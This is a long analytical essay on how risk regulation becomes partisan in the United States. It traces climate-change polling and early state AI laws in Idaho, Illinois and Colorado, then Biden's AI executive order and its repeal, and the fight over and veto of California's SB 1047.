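Climate change is the clearest American example of a physical risk that became a mark of party membership. In 2001, majorities of both parties attributed global warming mainly to human pollution (72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans), according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* By March 2026, the share had risen 18 points to 90% among Democrats and fallen 24 points to 28% among Republicans.

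The gap on policy is almost as wide. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,524 adults on whether the federal government should do more about warming. Pew has asked about this for a decade, and the gap has never been below 51 points.

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pollution is the main cause of warming | Gallup, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
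| Human pollution is the main cause of warming | Gallup, 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| The effects have already begun | Gallup, 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |
| Warming will threaten my way of life | Gallup, 2026 | 68% | 12% | 56 |
| News reports exaggerate the problem | Gallup, 2026 | 3% | 71% | 68 |
| The federal government should do more | Pew, 2026, in Insurance Journal | 87% | 31% | 56 |

Other environmental risks divide the parties less than climate change does. In the same Gallup poll, 6% of Republicans worry a great deal about climate change, while 38% worry a great deal about polluted drinking water (UPI, 2026). Democrats worry more than Republicans about every item on the list, including water. But Republicans' answers would not differ this much if they were indifferent to all environmental dangers, so something about climate change in particular must explain the difference.

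One explanation is that Republicans reacted against the people who were warning them. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to track the messages in news coverage over the same years. Scepticism rose and fell with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. On this account, Republican voters formed their views partly by hearing Democratic leaders take the opposite position.

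Two trends can move together because something else, such as a climate bill in Congress, drives both. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment in which they showed party cues to 3,000 Americans. This gives better evidence of cause, although they recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks whose workers are not a cross-section of the electorate. The result poses a problem for any campaign that wants a party leader's endorsement, because leaders rarely pass laws without speaking publicly, but a speech that wins votes in Congress may also lose support among the other party's voters.

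*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares two subjects on which many American conservatives reject the scientific consensus. Their doubts about climate change depended heavily on how much political news they received. Doubts about climate change also varied with what leaders were saying, over time, between countries and in experiments. Conservatives' doubts about evolution had no connection with political news, presumably because they come from religious upbringing. If so, a belief rooted in identity can survive without party cues, whereas a partisan divide over a risk may depend on leaders who keep supplying those cues.

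Neither study rules out a part for the conservative think tanks, since leaders need arguments and the think tanks had plenty to offer.

### Whether knowledge narrows the divide

In *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested whether people who know least about science disagree most about the risk of climate change. A representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated that risk from 0 to 10, answered basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solved numerical puzzles.

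The researchers also asked about values. Those they called hierarchical individualists favour clear social ranks and dislike collective interference with people in authority. Egalitarian communitarians prefer less ranking and want society to attend to individual needs. The individualists gave an average rating of 3.15 and the communitarians 7.4, a larger gap than party and ideology alone would predict.

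Overall, people with higher knowledge scores were slightly less worried, which was unexpected. Within each group, Kahan and colleagues found that higher scores went with slightly more concern among communitarians (a correlation of 0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1) and slightly less among individualists (−0.12). The two groups were therefore furthest apart among the people who knew most, as they were on nuclear power. These effects are small. A correlation of −0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in concern.

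Kahan and colleagues offered what they called a provisional explanation. One person's beliefs about the climate have no effect on it, but she can lose friends over them. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about warming may find his colleagues avoiding him, and so may a professor in Boston who calls the science a hoax. It therefore makes sense for each to believe what their friends believe, and knowledgeable people are better at finding reasons to do so. Olson's free rider similarly acts sensibly for herself while the group suffers.

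This account also weakens the prediction that rules about risks will provoke little cultural backlash. People who admire commerce and industry may resist evidence of a danger because accepting it would justify restricting both. A risk can threaten a group's standing if the remedy implies that the group's work, or something it admires, is harmful.

Later research has weakened Kahan's explanation more than the survey result. In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) object that Kahan confuses party loyalty with people's prior beliefs about the climate. Many Republicans accept that humans contribute to warming and some Democrats don't, so a person who rejects a new argument may be judging it by what she already believes. They also point out that a correlation with numerical skill cannot show what effect reasoning has.

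In experiments by Bago and colleagues, Americans judged six arguments about climate change, some for the scientific consensus and some against. One randomly chosen group had to remember a pattern of dots and answer within 28 seconds, which left little time to reflect. The other group could take as long as they liked. Reflection brought people's judgements closer to their earlier beliefs about the climate, but it did not increase the effect of party once the researchers accounted for those beliefs. Party loyalty may have shaped the earlier beliefs, so the experiments don't rule out its influence, but they are evidence against the idea that reflection makes partisans more partisan.

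In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated a different, better-known experiment by Kahan. In the original, people read a table of results on gun control, and skill with numbers stopped helping them when the correct answer was unwelcome to their side. The new study had 2,355 participants and covered five political topics, none of them climate change. It found that skill helped whether or not the answer was welcome. However, people at all skill levels were about nine percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it favoured their side, so identity did affect their judgement.

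The gap in opinion on climate change does widen among the scientifically literate, but the effect is weak, and nobody has shown that scientific education causes it. Bago and colleagues conclude that accurate information may help in the long run. If an AI safety rule has become partisan, better explanations of model testing would therefore be worth having, but party loyalty would still influence people's views of the rule.

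### COVID-19 and the ozone layer

COVID-19 endangered supporters of both American parties, but the restrictions meant to control it became partisan within months. People in majority-Republican counties spent more time away from home than people elsewhere. Wilson's classification helps explain why the opposition was so broad. Closures and mask rules burdened nearly everyone, including parents and churchgoers, so people didn't need company advertising to learn about the burden. The rules also raised questions about religion, schools and personal freedom on which the parties had disagreed for years.

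The ozone agreement had a calmer history. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit them. Melnick notes that American producers were slow to support the treaty but endorsed it once they realised it could bring them windfall profits. A limit on production makes a product scarce, so firms that may still sell it can charge more. Congress eventually taxed those profits away.

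The producers' change of position is therefore weak evidence that persuasion worked. It also came late, which fits Melnick's view that firms rarely originate the rules they profit from.

The distribution of costs distinguishes the three cases to some extent. The type of danger doesn't, because all three risks are physical and threatened supporters of both parties. The costs of the ozone treaty fell mainly on a small industry that could make money under it, and consumers could still own a refrigerator. Climate policy threatens coal, oil and the regions that depend on them, while the COVID-19 rules affected every household. But costs can't fully explain the divide over climate change, because the fossil fuel industry had as much to lose in 2001, when most Republicans still accepted that humans were the main cause. The behaviour of party leaders better explains why the gap grew afterwards. Ronald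 Reagan, a Republican president, backed the ozone treaty, which made it hard to portray as a Democratic cause.

Because these differences occurred together, it is impossible to tell from three cases how much each one mattered. In the burden it imposes, an AI safety rule starts out closer to ozone regulation than to climate or COVID-19 measures, because it applies to a few developers and requires nothing of ordinary households. It is less certain whether the developers could profit under the rule, which depends on whether compliance keeps competitors out. The rule would become more like the climate case if leaders of one party made it their cause, or if its opponents convinced people that it threatened their livelihoods or national pride.

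### Groups that are both

Groups united by identity and groups united by risk differ in degree, and one group can be both. AIDS physically threatened gay men in the 1980s, and they organised against it through the friendships, newspapers and meeting places they already had. The miners who wanted scrubbers in 1977 risked losing their jobs, and they also belonged to an occupation with its own unions and towns. People who campaign on AI safety may share an employer or a circle of friends as well as a concern about AI's risks.

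Groups also move along the scale between identity and risk. A group united by risk may acquire songs, heroes and enemies, and its members may marry each other. An identity group may take up a risk as a cause because a respected leader has done so.

A rough way to judge whether identity or risk unites a group is to ask what would remain of it if the danger disappeared. A residents' association formed to oppose a chemical plant would probably dissolve soon after the plant closed. The Catholic Church would survive any change in abortion law, and the Sierra Club would presumably go back to organising hikes.

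## The first US state laws on AI, 2017 to 2022

American legislators began work on AI before either party had a settled position on it. Members of the House of Representatives formed an informal AI caucus in 2017, and senators formed one in 2019, but Congress passed few binding rules. Subsidies are easier to agree on than binding rules, yet the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised computer chip manufacturing, passed the House by only 243 to 187, with votes from both parties.

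Jacobson and colleagues report that state legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, not counting the much larger number on self-driving vehicles and data privacy. They passed 19 measures, only six of which created new regulation. Among the others, Alabama passed a resolution praising its AI industry, Mississippi called for AI in a computer science curriculum, and New York and Vermont set up commissions.

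The three researchers studied five of those six laws, grouped into four cases from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They read committee testimony and floor speeches, traced amendments and compared votes. They also surveyed state legislators to compare what politicians believed about AI in general with what they did on particular bills.

### What state legislators wanted

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators. By early 2022, 129 offices in 44 states had answered, a response rate of about 2%. Nobody from California, where many of the leading AI developers are based, took part. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. People who answer an unsolicited email about AI are probably also more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

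Among respondents, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost all (96%) agreed that AI needs careful management, but this is a mild statement that commits them to very little. The parties differed more over the form regulation should take and over some uses of AI.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
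| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support a law on data privacy | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Risks outweigh benefits in recommending news and products | 53% | 48% | 5 |
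| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 |

Only 8% of Republicans chose self-regulation by industry, while 53% wanted government to monitor AI and offer incentives without formal rules. But Republicans were about 31 points less supportive than Democrats of building up the government's capacity and expertise in AI, which any serious supervision would need.

Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, by one standard deviation. Democrats ranked intergovernmental and international bodies, such as the United Nations and the European Union, higher than Republicans did. The parties agreed most closely on academics, whom both ranked second on average on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competitiveness.

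The survey could have missed a moderate partisan divide because it covered roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap of less than about 17 points on a question like the one about regulating now would not be statistically significant. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is too wide to put down to chance, though it could reflect who chose to reply.

### Four partisan triggers

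The researchers use the term "partisan triggers" for the four choices that can divide the parties: problem, policy tool, speakers and policy field. A bill about racial discrimination touches an existing dispute between the parties, whereas software whose workings nobody can inspect is a newer problem, and legislators have fewer habits to fall back on. Requiring companies to tell people when they use AI places little burden on anyone, but mandatory reports, bans and new public bodies revive old arguments about the size of government. Legislators can easily guess which side is theirs when businesses oppose civil rights groups, but it is harder when an industry wants the rule.

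Subsystem shopping means choosing which policy field to place a bill in. It resembles the older idea of venue shopping, in which campaigners pick the institution most likely to help them, such as a court when the legislature is hostile. A sponsor who shops for a subsystem might instead stay with the same legislature but present a bill on police software as one about government technology.

### Idaho: from bias to transparency

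In 2019 Idaho passed a law on pretrial risk assessment tools, programs that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence if released before trial. Reformers hoped these tools would replace money bail, which keeps poor defendants in jail because they cannot pay.

The sponsor, Greg Chaney, was a Republican. According to his *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (Chaney, 2019), the bill would have required proof that a tool was free of bias against protected classes before anyone used it, and would have stopped developers from withholding their methods as trade secrets. Resistance was strongest after it emerged that the tools could not pass the bias test, which meant the bill would in effect have banned them. A representative of the state's criminal defence lawyers told a House committee that money bail was the real injustice and that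 the danger from algorithms was speculative. One legislator denied that the tools took account of characteristics such as nationality.

Supporters then emphasised transparency. The bill narrowly passed committee, and the legislature removed the bias test. The resulting law opens the records behind each tool to "public inspection, auditing, and testing", according to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, and lets defendants review the calculation of their score.

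Only the final votes on Idaho's House Bill 118 were unanimous, though its passage is usually described that way. LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019) records that the House passed one version by 66 to 2. After the Senate amended the bill again, it passed 33 to 0 in the Senate and 60 to 0 in the House.

Civil liberties advocates and small-government conservatives supported Idaho's House Bill 118, on pretrial risk assessment algorithms, for different reasons. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) backed it, with amendments, because of racial bias in the tools. Haunschild (2019), writing in *House Bill 118* for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a conservative group that scores bills, rated it favourably on public access to information.

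Companies that insure bail bonds also backed the bill, since they lose business if courts release more defendants on the advice of software. Jeff Clayton, who ran their trade association, helped to draft and amend the bill and testified for it. Chaney had expected the makers of the tools to resist, but John Arnold, whose philanthropic organisation had developed a widely used one, endorsed the demand for openness. Arnold noted that it might drive private firms out of the field.

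Jacobson and colleagues treat Idaho as a case in which a racial framing threatened cross-party support and transparency restored it. The evidence that transparency restored support is stronger than the evidence that the racial framing threatened it. A Republican introduced the bias test, and the Boise television station KTVB reported that a Democratic senator cosponsored the bill. The most substantial objections came from defence lawyers who wanted bail reform, rather than from a Republican interest group. A test that no existing product could pass might have met opposition whatever kind of bias it measured.

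### Illinois: one subject, two votes

Illinois legislated twice on AI in hiring. Its 2019 law required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. Members of both parties voted for it, and it faced no serious outside opposition. Two representatives of the Chamber of Commerce registered their support at a House hearing.

Mary Flowers, a Democratic representative, worried that notification would give employers cover to use the software while doing nothing about racial discrimination. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that support for such a bill may be a "pseudo-consensus", in which some Republicans accept a light duty because it gives a new technology tacit approval and heads off stricter rules, while some Democrats accept it as a first step towards stricter rules.

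Under a 2021 amendment, employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person had to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to a state department. The amendment had no enforcement provisions. A Republican representative defended it as "dipping our toe in the water", but other members thought it would burden small businesses, and a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

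This comparison is one of the more useful in the study because both votes were in the same state and on the same subject. But the duty became heavier between the votes, and its purpose became more explicitly racial. It is impossible to tell from the votes which change reduced Republican support, or whether it took both. Most Republicans evidently still accepted the amendment, so the division was still at an early stage.

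### Colorado: insurers in 2021, facial recognition in 2022

A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from unfairly discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics when they feed outside data about customers, such as credit information, into algorithms and predictive models. Insurers must test for such discrimination and report to the state's insurance commissioner.

Supporters of Colorado's SB169 openly presented it as a matter of racial equity. Kuwik (2021), in *Restrict Insurers’ Use of External Consumer Data*, told a Senate committee that unequal access to affordable credit left Coloradans of colour with more expensive loans and therefore worse credit scores. Most legislators would have been able to tell from the witness list which side their party was on. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or wanted major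 changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it. No academic testified. All 25 sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CO SB169* (2021). The bill passed the House 41 to 23, and Jacobson and colleagues describe the outcome as a party-line vote.

They also describe the law as one of self-testing and self-reporting without enforcement, which somewhat understates it. The law lets the commissioner investigate how an insurer uses outside data, and use what the insurer submits in regulatory or legal action, according to the official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). Republican opponents were therefore voting against these powers as well as the testing and reporting requirements.

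A year later the same legislature restricted the use of facial recognition by state and local agencies. The bill also temporarily barred public schools from signing new contracts for the technology and created a task force to study it. Colorado Politics' *Lawmakers to debate limiting the use of facial recognition technology in Colorado* (2022) reported that the House had voted to roll back some of the Senate's limits. The chambers then had to negotiate a common text, which passed the Senate by 28 to 7 and the House by 53 to 12. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022) shows that about half of the Republican senators voted for it.

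At least one Republican, Senator Larry Liston, voted against the insurance bill in committee (Colorado General Assembly, *Vote Summary*, 2021). But in February 2022 he voted in the same committee to advance the facial recognition bill.

Jacobson and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. Six academics gave evidence on the facial recognition bill, all in favour. The opponents were a security industry association and Clearview AI, a young facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. No united group of customers spoke for these developers, whereas the insurers had spoken for themselves in 2021. A representative of the police chiefs favoured a pause on new purchases, although the chiefs also wanted amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB22-113* (2022). The bill also covered schools as well as the police, which made it harder to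 treat as another dispute about crime.

The researchers see the combination of schools and police as an example of subsystem shopping. It may have worked that way, but the votes don't show what motivated the sponsors, who may simply have been worried about cameras in schools. Racial discrimination was also among the arguments for the facial recognition bill, so raising it did not by itself drive Republicans away.

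A simpler explanation for part of the contrast is that the insurance law restrained private companies, while the facial recognition law, like Idaho's, restrained the government. The researchers touch on this in discussing civil liberties. A Republican who distrusts regulators may distrust a police database for much the same reason. With only four cases, nobody can separate this from the effect of the academics, the weak lobbying or the presence of schools.

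### How far the findings reach

The study covers only laws that passed, so it omits an unknown number of party fights over bills that failed. Colorado's insurance bill became law because Democrats had the votes to pass it alone. An identical bill in a divided legislature might have died in committee and never entered the sample. The choice was reasonable because enacted bills leave fuller records, and the study acknowledges that it excludes cases in which partisanship stopped a bill. The cases can show how a partisan division appears, but they cannot show how often this happens.

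Most of the evidence also predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which brought AI to a mass audience. Legislators in 2021 were thinking about job interviews, policing and insurance premiums. The survey had no questions about models that might help to make biological weapons or escape their developers' control, and none of the five laws addresses a catastrophe. Legislators also had few cues from national party leaders, whereas later surveys of the public suggest growing partisan divides.

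### What the findings would predict for safety rules

A duty to publish a safety plan or report serious incidents should have the best chance of cross-party support, because it resembles the disclosure duties in Idaho and in the first Illinois law. Severe risks from advanced models were also a new problem that was not associated with either party. According to the researchers, parties have more room to agree on such a problem than on a new version of an old dispute.

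Support is likely to fall as the duties become stricter. The survey item closest to model testing was a law requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products. About 45% of legislators said they would support one, with no significant difference between the parties. Respondents selected the laws they liked from a list, so those who did not select this one did not necessarily oppose it. A well-staffed agency with power to fine developers would raise the issues of formal regulation and government capacity, on which the parties differed.

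Much would depend on the AI industry. Safety rules bind private developers, so they don't appeal to the distrust of government that may have helped in Idaho and in Colorado in 2022. Developers' lobbying has also become more coordinated since Clearview testified almost alone. Because Republican legislators give more weight to companies' views, a united industry could make a dispute over costs partisan. Disagreement among developers would make that less likely. An established industry that feared losses from AI might take the role that bail insurers had in Idaho, though it would need a reason to care about catastrophic risk in particular.

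The effect of the choice of policy area is harder to predict. A national security framing might not keep the parties in agreement, since they were 36 points apart on autonomous weapons. Presenting the rule as part of an international effort looks even riskier, because the parties ranked bodies such as the UN so differently. University scientists would be safer sponsors, as long as legislators still saw them as independent of both the companies and the campaigners.

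None of this makes steadily growing partisanship inevitable. Colorado's legislators voted 91 to 7 in 2026 to replace their much-criticised 2024 AI law, according to The Sum & Substance's *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*. The clearest evidence against the four-trigger account would be a law that imposed audits and fines on frontier developers despite their united opposition and still drew substantial support from both parties.

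## US AI safety policy from the Biden order to its repeal, 2023 to July 2025

In the year after ChatGPT's release, Congress held hearings on AI but passed no law binding its developers, so President Biden issued an executive order. Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required American companies to tell the federal government about the most powerful models they were training. An executive order directs the agencies a president controls and needs no vote in Congress, so no Republican had to vote for this one, and the next president could revoke it without Congress.

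### What the order required of developers

The order takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the main duties on developers fill about one of them. They applied to any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The company had to report:

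- its training activities, and how it protected them from attack
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour), and how it kept them safe
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what it had done in response.

Until officials wrote a better definition, the duties covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. No publicly known model had yet reached the 10^26 threshold. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

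Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. But the order gave the government no power to stop a model's release, even if the company reported alarming test results.

Two days later the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models and write standards for testing them. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Department of Commerce, and companies took part voluntarily. After a year, it had a consortium of about 280 members and research agreements with leading AI companies, and had completed one test of a new model before release.

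### How closely safety and equity were bundled

The order also covered workers, privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. One of its eight principles committed AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights", and a separate section set out how agencies should pursue that aim. The order directed the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of civil rights law in cases involving AI, and the Secretary of Labor to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in hiring. By July 2024, Defense One (2024) had listed among the order's results a final rule that applied nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI.

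The order's civil rights section gave instructions to government departments, while its reporting duties applied to developers. Removing the whole civil rights section would not have changed what a company had to report about a dangerous model.

The order's definition of red-teaming connected safety with discrimination by giving "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as an example of the flaws that testers might look for. Companies were eventually to report tests based on NIST's guidance, so their safety reports could have covered discrimination. Until that guidance existed, the order listed the tests that companies had to report. These concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and models that copy themselves, but not discrimination.

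Safety and equity were linked more closely at the new US AI Safety Institute, whose first remit included both testing models and "mitigating algorithmic discrimination", according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). They were linked most closely in speeches. On the day the institute was announced, Vice President Kamala Harris was in London for the first international summit on AI safety. In a speech quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, she called existential threats profound but said that other threats were already hurting people and, to many of them, "also feel existential". She then described people harmed by faulty and discriminatory systems. Anyone who followed the speeches rather than the legal text could reasonably have concluded that the administration saw safety and equity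 as one programme.

### From a campaign pledge to the repeal

Donald Trump promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, before the reporting duties had taken effect. He also promised to ban the use of AI "to censor the speech of American citizens" (The Washington Times, 2024). His complaint was about speech, and he did not mention biological weapons or the cost of filing reports.

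The Republican Party (2024) included the pledge to repeal Biden's AI order in its platform on 8 July 2024, in a passage on innovation that also covered cryptocurrency and space travel. The party said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The platform did not identify those ideas or distinguish the order's safety duties from its other provisions.

Opponents outside the party had more specific complaints. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst quoted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, called the plank an unsurprising backlash against a president who had tried to make AI law "by executive decree". Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, told TIME that the order would burden small businesses. That objection is weak when applied to the reporting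 duties, since a small business could not afford a training run of 10^26 operations, but the order also called for extensive guidance on other subjects.

Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it 59th of 78 cancelled items, between one on vaccination for federal workers and one on the West Bank. The opening paragraphs justify the whole list by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but do not mention AI.

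Three days later Trump signed an order specifically on AI. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered American dominance in AI. It also called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" (Federal Register, 2025). Fortune (2025) pointed out that the order did not name the policies that were holding AI back.

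The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), reused the platform's sentence but changed what Biden's order was said to impose from left-wing ideas to "onerous and unnecessary government control". The objection to regulation now came first, although the complaint about ideology still appeared elsewhere in the document.

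### A renamed institute and the order on "woke AI"

The AI Safety Institute kept operating under its old name for several months after the order was repealed. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CIO Dive reported his complaint that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". Yet he wanted the centre to keep looking for vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons among the "demonstrable risks" it was to study.

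The centre stayed inside NIST as the industry's main contact for testing. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited support from both parties. An advocate who wants the work to continue has an obvious reason to describe the change that way. Even so, the official list of subjects still included dangerous capabilities, though it no longer included discrimination.

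On 23 July 2025 Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It criticised models that had changed the race or sex of historical figures to make pictures more diverse. The order applied only to federal purchases. TIME reported that the AI Action Plan, a national strategy published the same day, set the same condition on federal contracts. The plan also called for CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

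| Part of Biden's policy | Position at the end of July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Developers' duty to report training and test results | Cancelled, with no federal duty in its place |
| Government testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Continued at the renamed institute, still voluntary for companies |
| Instructions to agencies on discrimination by AI | Cancelled, though civil rights laws stayed in force |
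| Rules on the government's own use and purchase of AI | Rewritten in April, with a neutrality condition added in July |

### Did the bundling cause the opposition?

Trump cancelled both the equity provisions and the reporting duties in Biden's order, although the two were easy to separate, which suggests that equity was not his only objection. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order, told TIME during the campaign that every American should worry if Trump's team regarded national security safeguards as radical liberal ideas.

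The rival explanation, that Republicans opposed whatever Biden had done, fits poorly with what they kept. The repeal looks like strong evidence for it, because the order was revoked in a batch of 78 with no reason specific to AI. But the batch left out an order on building AI data centres that Biden had signed only six days before, which stayed in force until July. Republicans also kept an institute that the Department of Commerce had announced as created "At the Direction of President Biden".

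Hostility to compulsory rules explains more of the table. Trump ended the requirement on companies but kept voluntary testing. Congressional Republicans' attempt in 2025 to block state AI laws fits this pattern. But this explanation is also incomplete, because it doesn't account for the complaints about censorship and left-wing ideas, which were there from the beginning.

Republicans would probably have opposed the order without its equity provisions, but the provisions made their opposition easier to express. They gave Republicans a familiar label to use in their platform for an order that few voters had read. They also tied AI safety to an old dispute between the parties, as a racial framing had done with some state bills. Biden's sponsorship made the label believable. A survey experiment that varied the provisions and the named sponsor could separate these effects, which official documents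 cannot do because they contain only the reasons politicians chose to give.

Voters were less divided than the party platforms. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first to build extremely powerful AI. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the poll, favours regulation, and the question was worded rather favourably towards caution. Even so, the lack of a partisan gap suggests that the pledge to repeal the order was not a response to demand from Republican voters.

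### SB 1047, a safety bill without the equity provisions

A California bill of 2024 offers a useful comparison, because its duties on developers concerned catastrophes and left out bias in hiring, lending or policing. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who ran for Congress in 2026, introduced it as SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

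- write and follow a safety plan, and publish a version of it
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- be able to shut down the copies of a model under their control
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

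The bill also let the Attorney General sue and protected employees who reported dangers. The AI Now Institute describes these duties as "baseline documentation and review requirements", which understates them. A developer that failed to take reasonable care and caused a disaster could have faced very large penalties.

The state Senate passed the first version in May 2024 with one vote against. Wiener then weakened the bill by dropping a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for false statements, and by limiting the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Opposition grew anyway. The Assembly passed the amended bill in late August by about three to one, and nine senators voted against it when it returned to the Senate. This fits the finding from climate politics that resistance increases as a law comes closer to binding anyone.

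Democrats held the governor's office and more than three quarters of the seats in each chamber, so the same party both passed and defeated the bill.

### Who fought the bill, and over what

The campaign against SB 1047 was the first large organised effort to stop a bill on frontier AI safety. Its opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up funder Y Combinator. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress in May 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later his company was lobbying against the bill. The AI Now Institute treats this reversal as proof that the industry's support for regulation had been superficial. OpenAI said that frontier safety should be a federal matter, which is a respectable position, although Congress was not close to passing a law on it in the summer of 2024.

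Eight Democratic members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren of Silicon Valley, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they were "very concerned" about the bill's effect on California's innovation economy. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill ill-informed. Several of these politicians represented places where AI companies employ many people, which may explain their opposition better than ideology does. But Wiener also represented San Francisco, so politicians from districts with many technology companies did not all oppose the bill.

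Much of the argument was about open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and alter. Critics feared that a company such as Meta would stop publishing if it could be sued over what a stranger did with its model. Supporters answered that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, and that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on modifying a model. This was less reassuring for developers worried about cheap modifications that removed a model's safeguards.

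The $100 million threshold exempted start-ups in practice. Their investors replied that small firms build their products on open models released by large ones, and would suffer if large firms stopped releasing them. This was a prediction about how Meta would behave, which nobody could test in advance.

Critics also argued that makers of general-purpose tools should not be liable for their customers' crimes, just as a manufacturer of electric motors is not normally liable when somebody builds a weapon with one. Supporters pointed out that courts could already hold a careless manufacturer liable, and that the bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee of safety.

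The objection that the science was uncertain was harder to answer. Researchers had no agreed method of showing whether a model could cause a catastrophe, so a developer might follow its plan faithfully and still not know whether a court would find it careful enough. Opponents saw this uncertainty as a reason to wait, while supporters saw it as a reason to make companies start testing.

Scientists were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, opposed it. Other supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than a hundred employees of leading AI companies, and Elon Musk, who had by then endorsed Trump. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain.

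### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and accepted that it might have to act without Congress. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the simplest functions of a covered model, regardless of where people used it. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems could do.

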